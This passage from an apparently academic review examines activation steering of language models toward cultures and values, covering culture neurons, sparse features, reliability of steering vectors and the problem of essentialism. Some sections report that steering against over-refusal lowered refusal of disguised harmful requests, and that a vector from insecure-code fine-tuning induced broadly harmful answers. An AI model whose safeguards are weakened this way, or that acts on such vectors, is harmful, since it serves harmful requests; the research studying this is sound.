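On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons were not also specific to the associated language. Switching off only these "pure" culture neurons in Llama 3.1 8B worsened its predictions of text from the targeted culture about 76% as much as switching off all the culture neurons. The damage was largely confined to that culture, and switching off random neurons had almost no effect.

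"Pure" is too strong a word, though. A neuron that just misses the 1% cutoff for Persian still responds strongly to Persian. The cultural texts also included proverbs, poems and exam questions, so a neuron could be absent from the Wikipedia list because it responds to one of these genres rather than to a culture. Testing with English texts about Iranian life and Persian texts about Danish life would separate language from culture more convincingly.

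In *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) used a gradient-based score to identify neurons that contribute to understanding many cultures and others tied to one. Suppressing them lowered scores on cultural benchmarks by up to 30% but left general language understanding largely intact. The neurons for one culture also supported knowledge of related cultures. Namazifard and Galke had found no neurons common to all the cultures they studied and placed most culture neurons in the upper layers. Yamamoto and colleagues found theirs mainly in shallow to middle layers, so the location of "culture neurons" evidently depends on how researchers define them.

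Sparse autoencoders give more interpretable results. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,334 statements about 22 countries and kept the features whose activity revealed most about the country. Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey shared a feature for olives and olive oil, and 18 countries shared one for tea. China, Japan, South Korea and Thailand shared several features, some of which concerned Chinese places. Other features were mostly specific to one country, such as those for Indian cuisine and institutions or for sanctions against Russia.

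For each country, Khanuja and colleagues subtracted the average feature activity of the other countries from its own and turned the difference into a steering vector. They had Gemma 2 9B write creative texts and asked two language models to choose the version more faithful to the target culture. When the prompt didn't mention the country, steered text won 48% of comparisons against text from a prompt that did, and lost 24%. When steering was added to the prompt that named the country, the text won 55% of comparisons.

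This looks better for steering than the results of Veselovsky and colleagues, but a question with one right answer leaves no room for the richer local detail that a judge can reward in a story. For each country, Khanuja and colleagues also set the steering strength to the smallest value at which the steered texts scored higher than the prompted ones, which may have inflated steering's advantage unless they chose the strength on separate prompts. The benefit also varied by country. Out of 25 comparisons with prompting for each country, steering won 19 and lost 3 for Thailand, but won 5 and lost 11 for Egypt. When the prompt also mentioned Egypt, steering won 13 and lost 5, so the vector could add Egyptian detail but was apparently not enough to establish that the story was about Egypt.

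A feature for olive oil is also very different from a value. Steering with it could make a story more recognisably Greek without changing how the characters treat their parents or whom they trust, which are closer to what the World Values Survey measures.

### Steering by language

Vectors for a language are much easier to build than vectors for a culture, because parallel translations exist in many languages. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, used language-specific features to control which language a model writes in. If a model's representations of language and culture overlap enough, language vectors might also bring out cultural knowledge.

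Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7*, tested this idea in a public competition on cultural knowledge, with multiple-choice questions such as which sport men in Ireland most like to watch. Using sentences from FLORES, a collection of parallel translations, they subtracted the model's average activation on the other languages from its average on the target language. They added the result at layer 26 of Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model than those in the other steering experiments on culture.

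Their system scored 86.96% and came 7th of 17 teams, but this does not measure the effect of steering, because the prompt also named the region. In later comparisons with the same model without steering, the largest gain for any single locale (a language in a particular region) was 1.5 percentage points. Scores fell in some locales, and no configuration gained as much as half a point on average. The 1.5-point gain was the highest among many combinations of layer, prompt and locale, so it probably overstates what a developer could expect on new questions. Random vectors had effects close to zero. The effects of the language vectors varied more and included some clear losses, so these vectors did influence the scores but did not reliably improve them.

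This is unsurprising given how Al Ghussin and colleagues built the vectors. Parallel sentences have the same content in every language, so subtracting one language from another leaves differences in script, vocabulary and grammar and removes most of what people in different places would choose to talk about. Several regions also shared a vector. Mexico and Ecuador both got the Spanish one, which contains no information about how they differ. Al Ghussin and colleagues acknowledge that their method conflates language with culture.

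Other results support this. Veselovsky and colleagues, who call language a noisy proxy for culture, found that vectors made by contrasting a translated question with its English original worked less well than vectors made by stating the country. Their vectors from English prompts also increased localisation in other languages, so a cultural cue need not be in the culture's own language. The neuron studies suggest that language and culture overlap inside a model but are not the same.

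A product that infers a user's values from the language of the question would therefore treat Bengali speakers in Kolkata, Dhaka and London alike, and would give an Indian who writes in English the same defaults as an American. Asking users which perspective they want, or letting them describe it, avoids both mistakes and doesn't require a steering vector.

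## Context dependence: when the same vector acts differently

Dang and colleagues found that the same self-expression vector moved Qwen toward self-expression in workplace dilemmas and away from it in legal ones. People who ask a model to answer from a particular value expect the request to mean the same thing for every question, though the answers may differ. For example, someone who respects authority may obey her father at home but refuse when he asks her to lie to a judge.

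The test for whether a vector keeps its meaning depends on what has changed. If only the wording of a question changes, the vector should shift the answer by about the same amount. If the situation changes, the shift should match how people who hold the value respond, which may differ between a family and a court. Translating a question should not alter the shift, provided the user still wants the same perspective. A vector cannot simply be copied from one model to another, because the models' activations have different coordinates and often different lengths. A researcher has to build a new vector from the same contrast pairs and check that it changes the same answers in the same direction.

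### Rewording the question

Early steering studies mostly reported averages. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked at individual questions instead. They built mean-difference vectors for 40 datasets of two-option questions, mostly about a model's professed traits and opinions, in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each question they measured the desired answer's lead in raw score,

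$$m = z_+ - z_-,$$

at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line. The slope is the question's "steerability". A slope of 0.8 means that each unit of strength adds 0.8 to the lead, and a negative slope means that the vector works backwards on that question. In several datasets, almost half of the questions had negative slopes.

Part of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues had balanced the training pairs so that the desired answer was A as often as B, and Yes as often as No. The vectors still worked better when the desired answer was one letter or word rather than the other, and the better-performing option differed between datasets. Balancing keeps a general push toward "A" out of the vector, but it can't make a model equally easy to steer toward A and B.

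They also added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Datasets that steered well without these instructions mostly steered well with them (a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen), though steering had a weaker effect on average. Vectors tended to transfer less well when the instructions had changed the model's behaviour more. This correlation was weak, but it is unwelcome for steerable pluralism because users will often request perspectives that a model does not take by default.

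Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tried to predict the failures. They used 36 similar datasets and the same Llama model, and built each vector from seven prompt formats. The formats differed in whether they included a filled-in answer, an opening instruction, or five worked examples. Steering shifted raw scores the wrong way on about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst. Such a shift may not change the answer, so these figures overstate how often a user would notice.

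Vectors from all seven formats steered about equally well on average, but vectors from the same questions in different formats had cosine similarities ranging from 0.07 to 0.86. Within one format, drawing a new sample of 200 or more training questions gave almost the same vector (a cosine similarity above 0.99). A vector can be stable across samples of questions and still depend heavily on their format. The ethics probes whose predictions changed when Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan reworded the scenarios had a similar weakness.

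Two measurements on the training data, which researchers can calculate before steering, predicted success. One is directional agreement, the average cosine between the vector and the activation difference of each contrast pair. The other is how cleanly the positive and negative activations separate along the vector. Datasets with high values had larger effects and fewer reversals. Braun's later master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), supports both predictors. The two predictors correlate, so they may reflect a single property.

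### Where the reversals can come from

A difference-of-means vector contains everything that differed on average between the two sides of the contrast pairs. Suppose a researcher builds a respect-for-authority vector from stories in which a daughter obeys or defies her father. The obedient versions will probably also contain more affection. If the stories are instead about a witness who obeys or defies a judge, the obedient versions will probably be more formal and distant.

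Let the first entry of an activation stand for deference and the second for closeness. With made-up numbers, the average difference might be (1, 2) in the family stories and (1, −2) in the court stories. Suppose also that the model's willingness to defer in each setting rises along that setting's own difference. Adding the family vector in court then changes the willingness to defer by

$$(1,2)\cdot(1,-2) = 1-4 = -3.$$

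The vector that made the daughter more obedient makes the witness less obedient, although every label in the training data was correct. The reversal is understandable if the witness is a daughter whose father has asked her to lie under oath, because the vector steers the model towards obeying the father.

Averaging equal numbers of family and court pairs gives (1, 0), which raises deference by 1 in both settings. In the family setting, however, this mixed vector is less than half as strong as the family vector, which adds about 2.2 per unit of length. The mixed vector also has low directional agreement, since its cosine with either difference is only $1/\sqrt5 \approx 0.45$. Here the low value is a useful warning that "respect for authority" covers two things in the model. A researcher who raised the agreement by dropping the court pairs would get a vector that is stronger in the family setting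 but lowers deference in court.

Adding the same vector everywhere can also cause reversals. The effect of a small change on a score depends on the starting activation, so the same vector can raise the score on one text and lower it on another. If a text already expresses the value, the vector can also move its activation outside the model's usual range.

Goyal and Daumé found a failure of this kind when they steered four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. In Llama 3.1 8B, a mean-difference vector raised compliance with such requests from 0.84 to 0.92 and lowered the safety score on plainly harmful requests only from 0.97 to 0.93. But it lowered the safety score on disguised harmful requests from 0.55 to 0.27. All five methods they tried lowered the score on disguised requests in all four models, by varying amounts, even though the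 training examples included harmful requests that the model should refuse.

Their explanation is that the activations of disguised requests lie close to those of harmless ones, so a vector that increases compliance with harmless requests also increases compliance with disguised ones. They also found that steering models to trust a document in the prompt over their own memory made the models more likely to believe irrelevant or misleading documents. Similarly, an authority vector might pass every test with real parents and judges but still make a model defer to anyone who claims to be a police officer.

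### When the answer should change with the situation

An unsteered model's moral judgments already depend on the situation. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tested 22 models on 302 dilemmas about breaking a moral rule, such as whether to kill a gang leader to save hostages. The study then varied the descriptions while keeping the two options the same. One variation spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and a third replaced strangers with family or friends. Most variations made the rule-breaking option 5 to 15 percentage points more likely.

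In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, the shift was 12.2 points for close relationships, 10.5 for vivid suffering and 8.3 for explicit benefits. Most models reacted more to explicit benefits than to relationships. A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas poorly predicted whether its shifts resembled theirs, though 20 dilemmas are too few to rank individual models. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) likewise finds that situational prompts shift a model's value profile systematically. A value vector that had exactly the same effect with strangers and with family would represent few people.

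Sauter and Schirmer also found a direction for context sensitivity, and report that steering along it can make a model's judgments depend more or less on context. They suggest that a legal system may need less of this sensitivity and a personal assistant more. In the example of the daughter, a developer could separately adjust the weight of authority and how much it matters that the order comes from her father. Reducing context sensitivity would not by itself make a model fit for a court, since courts have to consider circumstances such as duress and self-defence.

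Niranjan, Jaidka and Yeo (2025) argue in *On the Limitations of Steering in Language Model Alignment* that steering toward social values works in simple prompts but becomes inconsistent in complex ones. They steered toward ideals such as equality and impartiality in prompts about people of different ethnicities and religions. In a hiring prompt, steering replaced a remark about the church with one about merit. In a prompt about the trial of Farooq Hassan, the unsteered model called him a serious threat, while the steered model wrote that he was not a party to the lawsuit. In a prompt about a student election, the steered model described Kwame Matthews, a black student, as the first Asian-American woman to become president.

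There is little evidence for a general pattern. These are the only three published comparisons, and each combined a different pair of vectors, so the differences could be due to the vectors as easily as to the situations. The paper identifies the model as GPT-2 XL, a weak model from 2019 whose output is often contradictory even without steering, but the layer and head counts it gives are those of GPT-J.

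### Other languages and other models

In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied twelve values that the Chinese government promotes, including harmony, patriotism and the rule of law. (This is a different group from the one that probed for ethical frameworks.) A language model wrote dilemmas on topics from the newspaper *People's Daily*, and human reviewers filtered the dilemmas and checked their translations into five other languages.

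Models answered the same dilemmas differently in different languages. Before steering, Mistral 7B's average support for the twelve values was 64 in Chinese and 91 in Russian. Steering added 19.9 points in Chinese but 1.8 in Russian. In Llama 3.1 8B, it added 18.1 points in Russian and 4.1 in English. Xu and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters more than the language, but their numbers support this only weakly. The average gain ranged from 1.3 to 8.8 points across the four models, and from 3.1 to 8.1 across the four languages in their main comparison. Some of this variation is a ceiling effect, because a model that starts at 91 has little room to improve.

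They also report that vectors from Chinese text worked in the other five languages. This is encouraging, but the vectors may represent something less specific than Chinese social values. In every dilemma, the rejected option put short-term or personal gain first. A vector that represented "don't be selfish" would raise the scores for both patriotism and friendliness, and it would probably work very well in other languages too.

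For other properties, transfer between languages is uneven. In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026), vectors from other languages raised the rate of the requested figures of speech from 12.1% to 20.4% on average. They often worked as well as vectors from the target language in English, Spanish and German, but were consistently worse in Bengali. *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025) finds that transfer is weaker between languages whose activations are further apart.

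Building a vector from several languages can help, much as mixing family and court stories did in the example. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared a sentiment vector built from word lists in many languages with one built from English words alone. In Gemma 3, the multilingual vector consistently did better for languages with less training data. In English, the two vectors' success rates differed by less than one percentage point in each of three models, though the rates ranged from about 45% to 95% across models.

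The dataset used to train a steering vector helps predict how well it will work across models. Tan and colleagues found that the datasets that steered well in Llama mostly steered well in Qwen too, with a rank correlation of 0.77, which fell to 0.59 when they changed the prompts. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) used a linear map to steer an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with vectors from its 1- and 3-billion-parameter relatives. Such a map requires the two models' output vocabularies to have a similar geometry. These results concern average success, so two models' authority vectors could be equally effective overall but have different effects on questions about fathers and judges.

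### Free-form text

Multiple-choice questions cannot show whether a steered model makes up facts, because it only picks A or B. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) had 13 models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters summarise chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. The researchers steered for topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity, using 100 contrast pairs for each property. Steering worked well at moderate strengths for every property except toxicity.

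Above a strength of about 2, the models began to add details that matched the vector but were not in the article, such as happy events. At higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the vector. Sentiment vectors caused more inventions than readability vectors did, which suggests that the risk is greater for content than for style. Values are closer to content, so in a dispute about a court order, a strong authority vector could lead a model to invent an order instead of giving more weight to the real one.

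Larger models tolerated steering better, but prompting also improved with size until it matched steering. Moderate steering combined with a prompt gave the best balance of control and quality.

### Fitting the push to the text

If adding the same vector regardless of context is the problem, one remedy is to steer only where needed. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun and colleagues checked where each token's activation fell on the line between the average negative and the average positive example, and did not steer tokens already beyond the positive average. In Gemma 3 4B, this reduced the damage to the text but also weakened control.

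Xu and colleagues used a gate in their study of Chinese social values that does almost the opposite. It adds a value's vector $v$ only if the activation $h$ is sufficiently aligned with it:

$$\frac{h\cdot v}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert} > \tau.$$

The gate is meant to leave unrelated texts unchanged. But $v$ points from rejecting the value to upholding it, so a text that strongly upholds the value is the most likely to open the gate, while one that rejects the value may leave it shut. The two rules can therefore conflict on a text that already upholds the value. A conditional method must determine separately whether a value is relevant and how strongly the text already expresses it, as ConVA does with its gate and its adjustable strength.

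Sparse features are one way to detect when a steering vector is relevant. Deng and colleagues added a language vector only at tokens where features for the original language were active, which left text in other languages unaffected. A developer could similarly use features for families and courts to choose between two authority vectors, but would have to know in advance which situations need separate vectors.

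Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, adapt the strength so that activations stay within their usual range. They first record activations from prompts where the model already shows the target behaviour. The method then uses the largest strength that keeps the steered activation within the range of these examples:

$$\alpha^* = \max \alpha \quad\text{such that}\quad d(h+\alpha v)\le\epsilon.$$

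The distance $d$ is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as larger in directions where the examples vary little. The limit $\epsilon$ is the distance within which 95% of the examples lie.

Suppose activations had one entry, the examples had a normal distribution with mean 4 and standard deviation 1, and $v = 1$. The range would extend to about 5.96. Steering would add 4.96 to an activation of 1, add 0.96 to an activation of 5, and subtract 1.04 from an activation of 7, so all three would end at the upper edge of the range. Moving every activation to the edge is useful for a behaviour such as refusing harmful requests, but less useful for a user who wants slightly more respect for authority.

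Vogels and colleagues' method scored 0.55 on average on three tasks with free-form answers, across six models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. A score of 1 means that steering corrected every answer that lacked the behaviour. Steering with a fixed strength of 1 scored 0.32. MERA, another adaptive method, scored 0.18 and often produced nonsense, so adapting the strength alone does not keep text coherent. Vogels and colleagues' method produced slightly less natural text than a fixed strength did, with an average perplexity of 4.7 compared with 4.3.

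Some of the new method's advantage probably comes from steering harder. In Gemma 2 2B, its average strength was 1.5 to 4 times that of fixed steering. On the refusal task, where the strengths were closest, fixed steering did just as well (0.93 against 0.92). Vogels and colleagues tried only two fixed strengths, so a better-tuned strength might have narrowed the gap.

Neither conditional nor in-distribution steering changes what the vector contains. Even with its strength kept in range, the family vector from the example would still push a witness away from obeying the judge, though less strongly. Fixing that error requires different contrast pairs or separate vectors for the two situations.

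### Effects that the user cannot see

A vector can also cause unwanted behaviour in areas that its label does not mention. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained a model on examples of insecure code. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of the retrained model and added the difference to the original model, which then gave harmful answers on many subjects unrelated to programming. In a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of coherent harmful answers rose from zero to 23% on one benchmark and 35% on another.

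The result depends on how the researchers built the vector. Vectors from a model trained on secure code had no comparable effect, so there is no reason to assume that an ordinary value vector would have one. The term "misalignment" may also be too broad, since both benchmarks consist of harmful requests and so mainly measure whether a model still refuses them. But the finding means that a developer cannot assume a vector is safe just because it came from a narrow task. Testing safety at one steering strength is also not enough, because the share of harmful responses rose at moderate strengths and fell to zero at the highest, where the text became incoherent.

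Users cannot check for such effects themselves, because steering leaves no trace in the prompt. In one example from *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of steering between 32 languages, a model answered a Russian prompt in Russian despite an instruction to use English. With a steering vector and no such instruction, it answered in English. A slightly greater tendency to side with parents or officials would be much harder to notice than a change of language, especially for someone who never sees the unsteered answer.

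Companies also hide instructions in system prompts, but people can read those once they are public, whereas a published vector would be a list of thousands of numbers. Its name would not help much, since a vector called "respect for authority" might favour fathers over judges. To evaluate the vector, outsiders would need the contrast pairs used to build it, the steering strength, and test results for different situations and languages. Because steering leaves a model's weights unchanged, Cao and colleagues recommend that safety evaluations test the system with its steering switched on, not just the weights.

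## Essentialism: what is lost when a culture or tradition becomes one direction

Even if a developer published everything needed to check a vector called "Danish values", critics could still object that Danes have no single set of values for it to represent. They would be accusing the developer of essentialism, which means treating a culture or tradition as having one fixed core that all its members share.

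### Essences, stereotypes and generalisations

In philosophy, an essence is whatever a thing must have to be what it is. The usual example is gold, whose atoms must have 79 protons. A metal without this structure isn't gold even if it looks like gold, and the structure explains gold's other properties. Psychologists have found that people often think about social groups this way. Someone who essentialises Danes assumes that an inner Danishness makes people Danish, explains most of what they do and hardly changes over time. If they think being secular is part of Danishness, a devout Dane will seem less Danish to them than a secular one.

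"Most Danes seldom go to church" is an ordinary generalisation about how many people do something. A survey can check it, and a devout Dane doesn't contradict it. It becomes a stereotype when someone applies it to a particular Dane without looking further. The stereotype is essentialist if that person thinks Danes are secular by nature, and so feels able to predict how a Dane would answer quite different questions. Someone who attributes Danes' secularity to schools or prosperity can stereotype them without being an essentialist.

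*AlignCultura* (2026) distinguishes stereotyping, under which it includes essentialist claims, from homogenisation, which treats an internally diverse culture as uniform. In its error analysis, an open-weight Qwen model stereotyped on 19.6% of prompts and homogenised on 23.5%. Essentialism as defined here can lead to both errors.

### One centre, one axis, differences only of degree

Let $x_i$ be the list of person $i$'s answers to a values survey, and let $m$ be the average answers in the rest of the world. A country's difference-of-means vector $v$ points from $m$ to the country's own average. We can write any member's answers as

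$$x_i = m + a_i v + e_i,$$

where $a_i$ is how far the person lies along the vector and $e_i$ is everything in their answers that the vector leaves out. A model that starts at $m$ can only reach points on the line $m + \alpha v$, whatever the steering strength $\alpha$. Treating $v$ as "the country's values" therefore amounts to assuming that people cluster around $a_i = 1$ and that $e_i$ is negligible. On that picture the country has one centre, one axis separates it from everyone else, and its members differ only in how typical they are.

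Suppose half of a country's people answer 1 to a question on a ten-point scale and the other half answer 9. The average is 5, which nobody answered. If researchers measure the distance from the average, as Dang and colleagues did on the cultural map, a model that always answers 5 gets a perfect score even though it is four points away from every person's answer. A model that always answers 9 is four points off the average but matches half the population. The Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares whole distributions, reverses the ranking, because it is 1, the maximum, for the model that always answers 5 and 0.56 for the one that always answers 9.

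If the rest of the world also averages 5 on this question, the country's vector has a zero for it, so the vector contains nothing about the issue that divides the country most.

### How much of the variation lies within countries

Few countries split so neatly, but people in the same country still differ a great deal. In *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (2016), Taras, Steel and Kirkman pooled 558 studies of work-related values and estimated that about 80% of the variation lies within countries.

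If the total variance is scaled to 1, country averages have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.2} = 0.45$, and people within a country have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.8} = 0.89$. If two countries' averages are 0.45 apart and the values follow a normal distribution, a random person from the higher-scoring country outscores a random person from the other about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the countries were identical.

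The 80% figure probably doesn't hold for every value, since countries may differ more on religion or homosexuality than on attitudes to work. Part of the 80% is also measurement error, because individual answers contain noise that cancels out in a country average.

Some of the variation within countries is political. *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community* calls "country as culture" an oversimplification and notes that people split politically over the moral foundations, with progressives giving special weight to equality. A vector for "American morality" would average over progressives and conservatives.

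Differences between societies may be simpler than differences within them. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* mapped norms for everyday behaviour in 90 societies. One dimension, from individualistic to binding morality, explained much of the variation when combined with a few concerns that people everywhere recognise, such as vulgarity and inconsiderateness. This is good evidence that a single axis can help compare societies, though the axis does not describe how the members of one society differ.

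A cruder axis from Western to non-Western would place populations with opposite moral tendencies near the same end. In *Small-scale utilitarianism*, members of a Mayangna and Miskito farming population in Nicaragua more often accepted sacrificing one person to save several than did any population in a large cross-cultural study. A small-scale population in Papua, Indonesia, had shown the opposite tendency.

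### Where the reduction enters

Much of the reduction happens before anyone computes a vector, when researchers choose a stand-in for culture. Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) reviewed 90 papers in *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* and found that none explicitly defined culture. The most common stand-ins were geographical region (37 papers) and language (35). Adilazuarda and colleagues point out that everyone belongs to several cultures at once, through religion, class, profession and region, and that the situation affects which of them matters. They also note that the usual stand-ins follow Western debates about diversity and so tend to miss caste.

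Anthropologists distinguish between thin and thick description. A thin description reports from the outside that people of some type believe or do something, while a thick one includes their own account of the context and their reasons. A contrast pair can show a daughter obeying her father, but unless it also gives her reasons, a vector computed from it cannot distinguish respect from fear.

In *Break the Checkbox*, Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025) gave five models the ten survey questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map in four formats: with the original answer options, with the options reversed, and as open propositions with or without an instruction to take a clear stance. They asked the models to answer as a person from Germany, Bangladesh or the United States. When GPT-4o answered in English as a Bangladeshi, it matched the survey on 80% of the questions with the original options and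 on 40% with the reversed ones.

Kabir and colleagues also conclude that models match cultures better in open formats, but their evidence is weaker. In English, with partial credit for near misses, the original format gave the best match in 2 of 15 combinations of model and country, compared with about 4 expected by chance. The published Bengali results seem to contain a copying error, because the scores for three of the four formats are the same as the English scores for the neighbouring format in all five models.

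The study also represented each country with a single persona, a married, upper-middle-class man of 52 with a higher education, from Berlin, Dhaka or New York. Kabir and colleagues chose these attributes because earlier work had found that they brought models closest to the survey data. That choice favors the models, and the study doesn't show how well they would represent a poor woman from a Bangladeshi village.

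Using a few survey questions as a target also assumes that the answers predict the rest of an outlook. Khan and Casper (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, call this assumption extrapolability. They found that a model's alignment with a culture on some dimensions did not reliably predict its alignment on others. An essentialist would expect it to, because on that view all of a culture's answers come from the same core.

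Survey data can even blur cultures together. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, fine-tuned a separate version of a model for each of ten cultures and tested every version on offensive-language detection for every culture. If $M_{ij}$ is the accuracy (F1) of the version for culture $i$ on texts from culture $j$, their measure of distinctiveness is

$$D=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{M_{ii}}{\max_j M_{ji}}.$$

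The score equals 1 when each culture's own version does best on that culture's texts. With World Values Survey data alone, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.76. Adding NormAd, a collection of everyday situations and the norms that apply to them, raised its score to 0.89, but raised the scores of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B by only 0.02 each.

Narratives consistently made cultures more distinct only when NormAd was combined with the survey, although the claim in the abstract covers narratives in general. When Wikipedia articles were added as well, distinctiveness fell back to 0.76 in Llama and dropped below the survey-only score in the other two models. The measure is also relative, so $D$ could be 1 even if every version detected offensive language poorly. The culture labels were broad too, with Iraq and Jordan representing Arab culture and Argentina and Mexico representing Spanish culture.

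Language models often write the texts for contrast pairs, as Gemini did for Dang and colleagues. A model asked to invent a typical Vietnamese family dispute will probably produce the version most common in its training text, which outsiders may have written. Reviewers can remove an implausible dispute, but they can't easily notice which kinds of families never appear.

The last reduction happens when a system assigns a user to a culture. Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) found in *Presumed Cultural Identity* that a first name in the prompt can shift a model's suggestions toward the culture associated with that name. Models tended to link a name used in several countries to one dominant country. Pawar and colleagues acknowledge that their own analysis equates country with culture.

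Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues compared six ways of conveying a user's background to seven models in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*. The effects of the cues correlated highly, but the models' answers still varied enough between cues to change conclusions about bias. A product that used names to choose a culture vector would therefore add a guess about the user to the simplification already in the vector.

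### One Kant and one kind of fairness

An ethical tradition comes closer to having an essence than a nation does. Someone who thinks that only consequences matter is not a Kantian, even if they call themselves one. But people who accept a tradition's basic commitment still disagree about what it means and what follows from it.

Kant gave several formulations of his supreme principle. Under one, people must act only on principles that they could will everyone to follow. Another forbids treating people merely as means. Kant held that one must not lie even to a murderer who asks where the intended victim is hiding. Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian philosopher, has argued that the first formulation permits this lie and the second forbids it. A researcher who puts one formulation into the instructions for a "Kantian vector" therefore takes a side in the dispute, probably without meaning to.

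Utilitarians may similarly disagree about whether to break a promise, because some judge each act by its consequences and others ask which general rules would have the best consequences. VISPA's pool of values has a single entry for Confucianism, although the early Confucians Mencius and Xunzi disagreed about whether human nature is good. Current vectors may be too blunt for the choice of which version to represent to matter much. Xu and Sun found that vectors made from instructions that only named a framework behaved much like vectors made from full definitions. If these vectors cannot separate Kantian views from utilitarian ones, they are unlikely to capture differences among Kantians.

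Moral psychologists also dispute whether one set of categories fits everyone. For *Morality beyond the WEIRD* (2023), Atari, Haidt and colleagues used data from 25 populations to develop the MFQ-2 questionnaire. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) They found that fairness splits into two foundations, equality (giving everyone the same) and proportionality (rewarding people according to their contributions). PsyPost (2024) quotes Atari's bolder suggestion that the nature of morality itself might vary between cultures. One limitation it reports is that participants had to be educated enough to complete the surveys online.

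By contrast, *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* tests the older five foundations in 30 societies with a short questionnaire and reports that the structure holds in both WEIRD and non-WEIRD cultures. The two findings are partly compatible, because a questionnaire designed around one fairness foundation may not contain the items that would reveal two. Even if the same questions group together in every country, people with the same convictions may use the answer scale differently, which would make the countries' averages hard to compare.

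Yu and colleagues built a single Fairness vector for steering and measured its effects with the MFQ-2. Someone who wants equal pay for all and someone who wants pay to depend on effort both care about fairness. Such a vector could favour either view, depending on the examples used to build it. Progressives put particular weight on equality, so a developer could introduce a political slant under a label that looks neutral.

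### What can be said for coarse targets

A model without steering is not neutral either. The GPT models that Tao and colleagues tested already answered like people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries, so refusing to use country averages leaves that default in place for everyone.

One can work out when an average is an improvement. Suppose a country's answers have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the model always answers $t$. The average squared distance between the model and the country's people is

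$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x-t)^2\big]=\sigma^2+(\mu-t)^2.$$

Steering from the default to $\mu$ removes the second term, which is largest for the countries furthest from the default. It cannot reduce the first term, which is the disagreement among a country's people.

In the country where half the people answer 1 and half answer 9, a model that answers 9 by default has an average squared distance of 32 from people's answers. Steering it to 5 halves this to 16, but the average absolute distance stays at 4, and the model, which used to match the people who answer 9, now matches nobody's answer. Steering to a coarse target is therefore reasonable when a country's answers form one broad cluster far from the default, but hard to justify when the country is polarised.

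The other reply is that a vector can be a useful tool without being a theory of a culture. Researchers can add a vector to a model's activations without believing that Danes share an essence, just as they can publish an average income without implying that everyone earns it. This seems right about the mathematics, but calling the vector "Danish values" implies something about Danes in general that calling it "average answers of Danish respondents to ten survey questions" does not. Even with a careful label, someone who reads the steered model's fluent advice on how to treat their parents sees no margin of error.

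### A panel of personas in place of one vector

*Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) presents DISCA, a method intended to account for disagreement within a country. DISCA adjusts the scores that a model gives to two answer options, A and B, and doesn't change the model's activations.

For each country, DISCA runs the model with four persona prompts based on World Values Survey data: one for a young adult, one for a middle-aged adult, one for an older adult, and one for the whole population. DISCA moves the model's preference between A and B toward the average of the four personas. It then searches nearby for a compromise that no persona strongly opposes, and keeps less of this refinement when two runs of the search disagree. Finally, it pulls the result toward a running average of its earlier decisions for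 that country.

The main test used MultiTP, a multilingual set of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. It measures six preferences, such as saving the young over the old or more lives over fewer. The score is the distance between the model's six preferences and those of people in the country. These are the averages over 20 countries for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model:

| Method | Distance from human preferences |
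|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.454 |
| Prompt describing the country's average values | 0.452 |
| Fixed country vector | 0.430 |
| Average over six demographic personas | 0.364 |
| DISCA | 0.346 |

The fixed country vector reduced the distance by 5%, compared with 24% for DISCA. The vector was fairly crude, since Dao-Sy and colleagues added it at only one layer and one strength, and they note that a more thorough search might have found a better direction. The contrast prompts were also essentialist. One side asked the model to answer as someone from the country who holds a value common there, and the other as someone with the opposite values, as if nobody in the country held them.

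Most of DISCA's advantage, however, comes from averaging the personas and from the running country average, not from its handling of disagreement. When Dao-Sy and colleagues removed the refinement, the distance fell slightly in all seven models they tested. The running average pools all six preferences into one number for the country, and by the last of a country's 310 dilemmas it accounts for 93% of the final score. Late decisions therefore depend far more on that number than on the dilemma itself. The benchmark also rewards less extreme answers, which averaging tends to produce.

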